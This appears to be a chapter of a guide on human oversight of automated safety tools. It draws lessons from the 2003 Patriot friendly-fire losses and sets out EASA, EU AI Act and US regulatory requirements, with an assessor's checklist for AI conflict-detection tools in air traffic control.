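The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at those it classifies as hostile. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot died. In a third friendly-fire incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

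Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributory factors. The classification criteria were far broader than the threat from Iraq required. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery lacked some identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

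After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had launchers put on standby so that crews could check again before firing. Then Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F/A-18. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, the director either didn't know that the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure. The precaution adopted after the first accident contributed to the second, which is a strong argument for retesting even a simple change to a procedure.

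John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led its human-factors review of the losses. He had warned about the use of automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, and he says that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. He is not a neutral judge of his own warning, but other evidence supports his view that the problems were known. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that developers had not fully corrected this and that the information had not reached operator training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that another weakness, in the electronic identification of friendly aircraft, had appeared in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody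 had properly fixed it.

The reviews largely agreed on what to do:

| Recommendation | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Give operators more control over firing (Hawley's team and the Defense Science Board) | A new setting, Weapon Safe, requires an operator to consent to each engagement, and the chain of command provides more oversight | Friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of upgraded software |
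| Develop much greater expertise in crews (Hawley's team) | Training includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators to question the system's classifications. Units can obtain extra training equipment | By 2017, courses were not substantially longer, and the Army still moved people on before they became proficient |

The column of changes shows that the Army preferred things it could buy or install. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a successful demonstration of training built around deliberate practice with expert instructors. Units could then get the equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new way of teaching, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

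Hawley gives a convincing administrative reason for this. When a test revealed a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitored its progress. If the fault was in training or procedures, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to acknowledge the problem or plan a remedy. Officials often dismissed human performance problems as training issues to fix later, and most of those were never addressed.

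*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, places more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor developed Patriot. They put off getting feedback from operators until the system was nearly complete, when its basic design could no longer change. The study argues that more experienced crews would probably not have reduced the risk much, because crews had so little time and information. Hawley also criticises this style of development, but puts more weight on expertise.

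The Tornado case doesn't settle the matter, partly because the sources disagree about how much time the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, and Hawley says less than ten seconds. An expert crew might have used a minute well but could have done little in ten seconds. Narrower classification criteria might have saved the aircraft in either case, so it made more sense to fix the design first.

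*Machine Failing* describes Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit whose planning tool developed loading problems during the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. The unit's developers worked with users and made several fixes within 12 hours. This was a single operation, and an error in scheduling flights is less dangerous than one in firing missiles. Developers of a conflict tool shouldn't change it that fast without retesting, but they could at least reply to users within the same time.

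In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck (2025) reports that a command investigation into the US Navy's shooting down of one of its own jets found a long pattern of both poor training and faulty equipment.

### Why lessons get lost

The law obliges controllers to report certain events, but they choose what else to mention, and many faults go unreported because people have found a way round them. Ten sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer *John S. McCain* turned suddenly and hit a tanker. According to *Machine Failing*, operators had regularly disabled the touch screen that controlled the steering, to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. A workaround is as useful to developers as a complaint, so observers should ask about any they see.

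An organisation can estimate how much goes unreported by comparing reports with recordings. In the invented log, controllers rejected ten unsafe advisories. If they reported only three, the reporting system missed seven. Reporting has to be quick. For example, a controller could press a key to mark the moment and add a spoken note after the shift. If controllers had to give a written reason for every rejection, they would mostly pick the first one on the menu.

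Fear of blame also keeps people quiet. After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* observes that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid the design process. The 153-page official report on the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system. A controller who expects such an inquiry has good reason not to report a mistake voluntarily.

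EASA notes that official safety investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility. An organisation can apply the same principle to its own reviews. Before the tool goes live, the organisation should decide who may see controllers' names and promise not to use rejection counts in staff appraisals. Controllers who think managers are counting their rejections might start accepting advisories they doubt.

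Contracts can keep the air traffic organisation and the supplier from sharing what they know. The organisation has the recordings and the supplier has the model, and either may treat its part as confidential. EASA expects those entitled to the data to have timely and complete access, with the tools and documents needed to make it readable. The organisation should write this access into the contract before it buys the tool, along with how quickly the supplier must respond, who pays for a fix and whether the supplier may train on the data. If controllers object to sending voice recordings outside the organisation, a transcript without names is often enough.

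People also stop reporting when nobody replies. Every report needs a named owner and a reply date, even if the answer is that nothing will change. The reply about the airport traffic in the override log could be a few lines long: "You were right about the descending traffic. The tool didn't account for our agreement with the next sector, and the supplier is adding it. We are still investigating ten unsafe turns in the same traffic. Until we tell you otherwise, ignore the tool's advisories for these aircraft and solve the conflicts yourself."

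## What regulators require and how to judge the evidence

European aviation law does not yet have binding rules specific to AI in air traffic control, but its general rules apply to a conflict tool as they would to a new radar. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, an air traffic organisation must assess the safety of any change to its equipment, procedures or staffing before the change goes live. Regulation (EU) 2015/340, on controllers' licences, requires conversion training if that assessment finds that controllers need it. If the assessment overlooks the risk that controllers will rely too much on the tool, the organisation therefore has no legal reason to train them against it.

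EASA has remarked that the air traffic regulation has no human-factors requirements for equipment design. A new AI rule for controllers' displays therefore has no existing usability rules to build on, as a rule for the cockpit would. For aircraft, EASA can also issue a special condition, which sets requirements for a design that the existing rules don't cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2022) is one such condition, which EASA considered necessary partly because its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover AI explainability.

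### What EASA has proposed

EASA is writing the new requirements in two stages. It published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers EASA's Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA still had to respond to them in September.

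The proposal would not bind air traffic organisations by itself. Its full title (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025) describes it as detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA issues such documents to show how applicants can comply with binding regulations, and applicants can usually propose another way. The second proposal is meant to connect the general standards to the regulations for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not yet appeared in September.

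EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 17 sets of rules that EASA intends to amend. These rules include the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences, so the second proposal could affect both the tool and the training.

The terms of reference also base the work on EASA's 2024 guidance, so the human-factors part of the proposal is likely to resemble the objectives described in earlier sections. In its slides on the proposal, however, EASA moves over-reliance from the ethics objectives to the human-factors ones. It fits better there, because an organisation that can complete an ethics assessment at a desk still has to watch controllers use a tool to find out whether they rely on it too much.

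| Document | Status in September 2026 | What an assessor can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations on air traffic services and controllers' licences | Binding | Requiring a safety assessment, and any training it shows to be necessary |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed, with comments closed | Seeing which general standards EASA intends to set for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | Planned | Nothing yet |
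| Concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Finished guidance | Detailed objectives for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft guidance, with comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Early thinking on Level 3 |

A supplier who advertises a Level 3 tool as "meeting EASA requirements" is claiming too much, because EASA has only draft guidance for that level.

EASA suggests in its September 2026 conference paper that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification, a formal check that a tool is fit for its purpose, if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Suppliers may also try to use this principle, arguing that a controller who has to accept each advisory is verifying it. The experiments described earlier make this hard to believe, since doctors with time to think still accepted many wrong answers. The supplier should have to show how many wrong advisories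 controllers catch.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems. In most sectors these duties fall directly on the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it.

In aviation, the Act works mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. Under that article, the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Air traffic organisations will therefore have new duties only once the Commission has written them into aviation rules.

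Section 2 includes Article 13, on information for deployers, and Article 14, on human oversight. It does not cover deployers' duties, monitoring after sale or incident reporting. A separate aviation law already requires controllers to report certain events within 72 hours.

The original Article 108 did not cover the parts of aviation law on controllers' licences and training. The EU corrected this in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, including two on controllers and the organisations that train them. The regulation calls this a technical correction, but it matters here because the Commission previously had to consider human oversight when writing rules for equipment, though not when writing rules for the people who would oversee it.

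### What the Act requires in other sectors

The Act's ordinary rules apply to power grids, because Annex III lists safety components used in supplying electricity, gas, heating and water as high-risk systems. The Act also covers medical devices, through Annex I, although the Commission may limit some duties where device law already gives equal protection. Marine equipment, like aviation, is handled through its own sector's rules, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

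The 2026 amendments delayed most of the high-risk duties and changed the wording of some others:

| Article | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff | Since February 2025, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 13, information | Providers supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
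| 14, human oversight | Providers design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of over-reliance, and override or stop it | As for Article 13 |
| 26, deployers | Deployers follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | As for Article 13 |
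| 72, monitoring after sale | Providers collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| 73, serious incidents | Providers report to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

The European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which do not include Articles 72 and 73. But both articles apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1. Until those rules apply, it is hard to say which systems have to comply with the two articles. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

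The high-risk duties apply to a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An assessor should therefore ask when the first unit of the model entered service and request a list of design changes since then.

Article 4 is now weaker. It used to require organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A record of attendance at a general course may well be enough to comply, but it would not show that staff can catch a tool's errors. The doctors in Pakistan often failed to catch them after 20 hours of training.

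Article 14 is more relevant because it names automation bias and requires providers to help people stay aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, though, and in the spacecraft experiment a warning alone did little to help. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that people must catch, so two suppliers could offer very different evidence and both claim to comply.

Suppliers can also use the definition of a safety component to argue that the duties don't apply. Under the amended Act, a system used solely for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health or safety is. If a supplier calls its grid tool "performance optimisation", the assessor should ask what would happen if the tool gave bad advice and the controller followed it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk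 systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, but these could change.

### Three regulators in the United States

The FAA buys and runs the American air traffic system, so it can set requirements through its contracts. Its *Human Factors Design Standard* covers displays, alarms and automation in the equipment it acquires. European air traffic rules lack a general design standard of this kind. The weakness is that the FAA also oversees its own air traffic service, although through a separate office. Outsiders depend on what the agency publishes, so the unanswered questions from Congress about SMART matter.

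The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed system of the three. Its regulations have long required control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art human factor principles" and licensed operators to pass regular tests. The review guide described earlier is not binding on applicants, but it sets out what NRC staff will look for. A 2025 executive order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, so an assessor should check the current text before relying on any of this.

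The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether a decision-support tool counts as one can depend on its explanations. Under US law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and are not meant to rely primarily on them. This exemption has the same weakness as the argument about verified outputs in aviation, because professionals who can review a recommendation may not do so.

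For devices that it does regulate, FDA guidance recommends testing with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. That is enough to find many design faults but not to show that errors are rare. If all 15 complete a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, by the earlier formula for tests with no failures.

### An assessor's checklist

The checklist below is for anyone judging the evidence for a tool, whether for a regulator, a buyer or the organisation's own safety department. The last column separates regulation, including guidance, from research. The AI Act's articles are law for high-risk systems in sectors such as power grids from the dates given above. For air traffic control, they show what the Commission has to consider.

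| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What is the tool for, and what should nobody use it for? | A list of outputs, the decision each one feeds, the level of automation on a named scale, and the operating limits | **Regulation:** AI Act, Article 13; EASA guidance |
| Does each thing the controller must know have a source? | A table that assigns every fact to the display, the training or a procedure, with no gaps | **Regulation:** EASA guidance, for explanations. **Research:** task analysis, for the full list |
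| Are the explanations true? | Checks against the tool's real behaviour, with separate figures for each type of traffic | **Regulation:** EASA guidance |
| Did controllers practise with the tool's errors before live use? | Course records that list the errors, including missed conflicts as well as bad advisories | **Regulation:** aviation law, but only for training that the safety assessment shows to be necessary. **Research:** practice with errors |
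| Did the validation study use seeded errors? | The number and types of errors, how many controllers caught in time, and what they thought was wrong | **Research** |
| Do the pass marks predate the results? | A study plan with a date before the first run, and a record of any later changes | **Regulation:** nuclear guidance |
| Were the participants real controllers who had no part in the design? | Their jobs, experience and earlier contact with the project | **Regulation:** nuclear and medical-device guidance |
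| Can controllers override the tool, and do they when it is wrong? | A demonstration of the override, and results from runs with wrong outputs | **Regulation:** AI Act, Article 14, for the ability. **Research:** for the results |
| Can the slower controllers take over in time? | Takeover times for each person, including runs with several conflicts at once | **Regulation:** EASA guidance, for timely warnings. **Research:** measured times |
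| Can controllers still work without the tool? | Regular results from sessions with the tool off | **Regulation:** aviation law, for refresher training. **Research:** separate tests without the tool |
| Did anyone compare each update with the version on which controllers trained? | New errors by type of traffic, and the briefing or test that followed | **Regulation:** aviation law, for assessing the change. **Research:** the comparison |
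| Did any finding lead to a change? | At least one finding that the assessor can follow from the original report to a retest | **Regulation:** AI Act, Article 72, for monitoring. **Research:** following findings to a retest |

A supplier can, without breaking a rule, leave out the checklist items that come only from research. Seeded errors are the most important of these, because a study without any can't show whether controllers would notice a wrong advisory. If they are missing, the assessor should ask for another trial before approving any claim that controllers act as a safeguard, even if the other checklist results are good.

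Failing to date the pass marks is a less serious flaw if the raw results are available, because the assessor can apply their own standard. Using participants who helped design the tool is a bigger problem, because no reanalysis can remove the effect of what they already knew.

A file in which no finding led to a change deserves suspicion, even if every test result is good. It is more likely that the tests were too easy or that nobody acted on the results than that the design and the course were right the first time. The assessor can ask to see the worst run and what the team did about it.

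Checking every item in a large file can take weeks. An assessor can start more quickly by choosing one fact that controllers must know and tracing it through the file. In the running example, that fact could be that the tool has no weather data. It should appear in the analysis of what controllers need, on the display or in the course, and in at least one seeded error.

Suppose the file shows that 12 controllers each received one advisory to turn towards a storm, and five accepted it. The developer then added the line "Weather not considered" to the display and repeated the test with 12 other controllers, none of whom accepted the turn. The improvement is probably real, though the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 22%. If the developer had retested the same 12 people, they might have rejected the turn because they remembered the storm from their debriefing.
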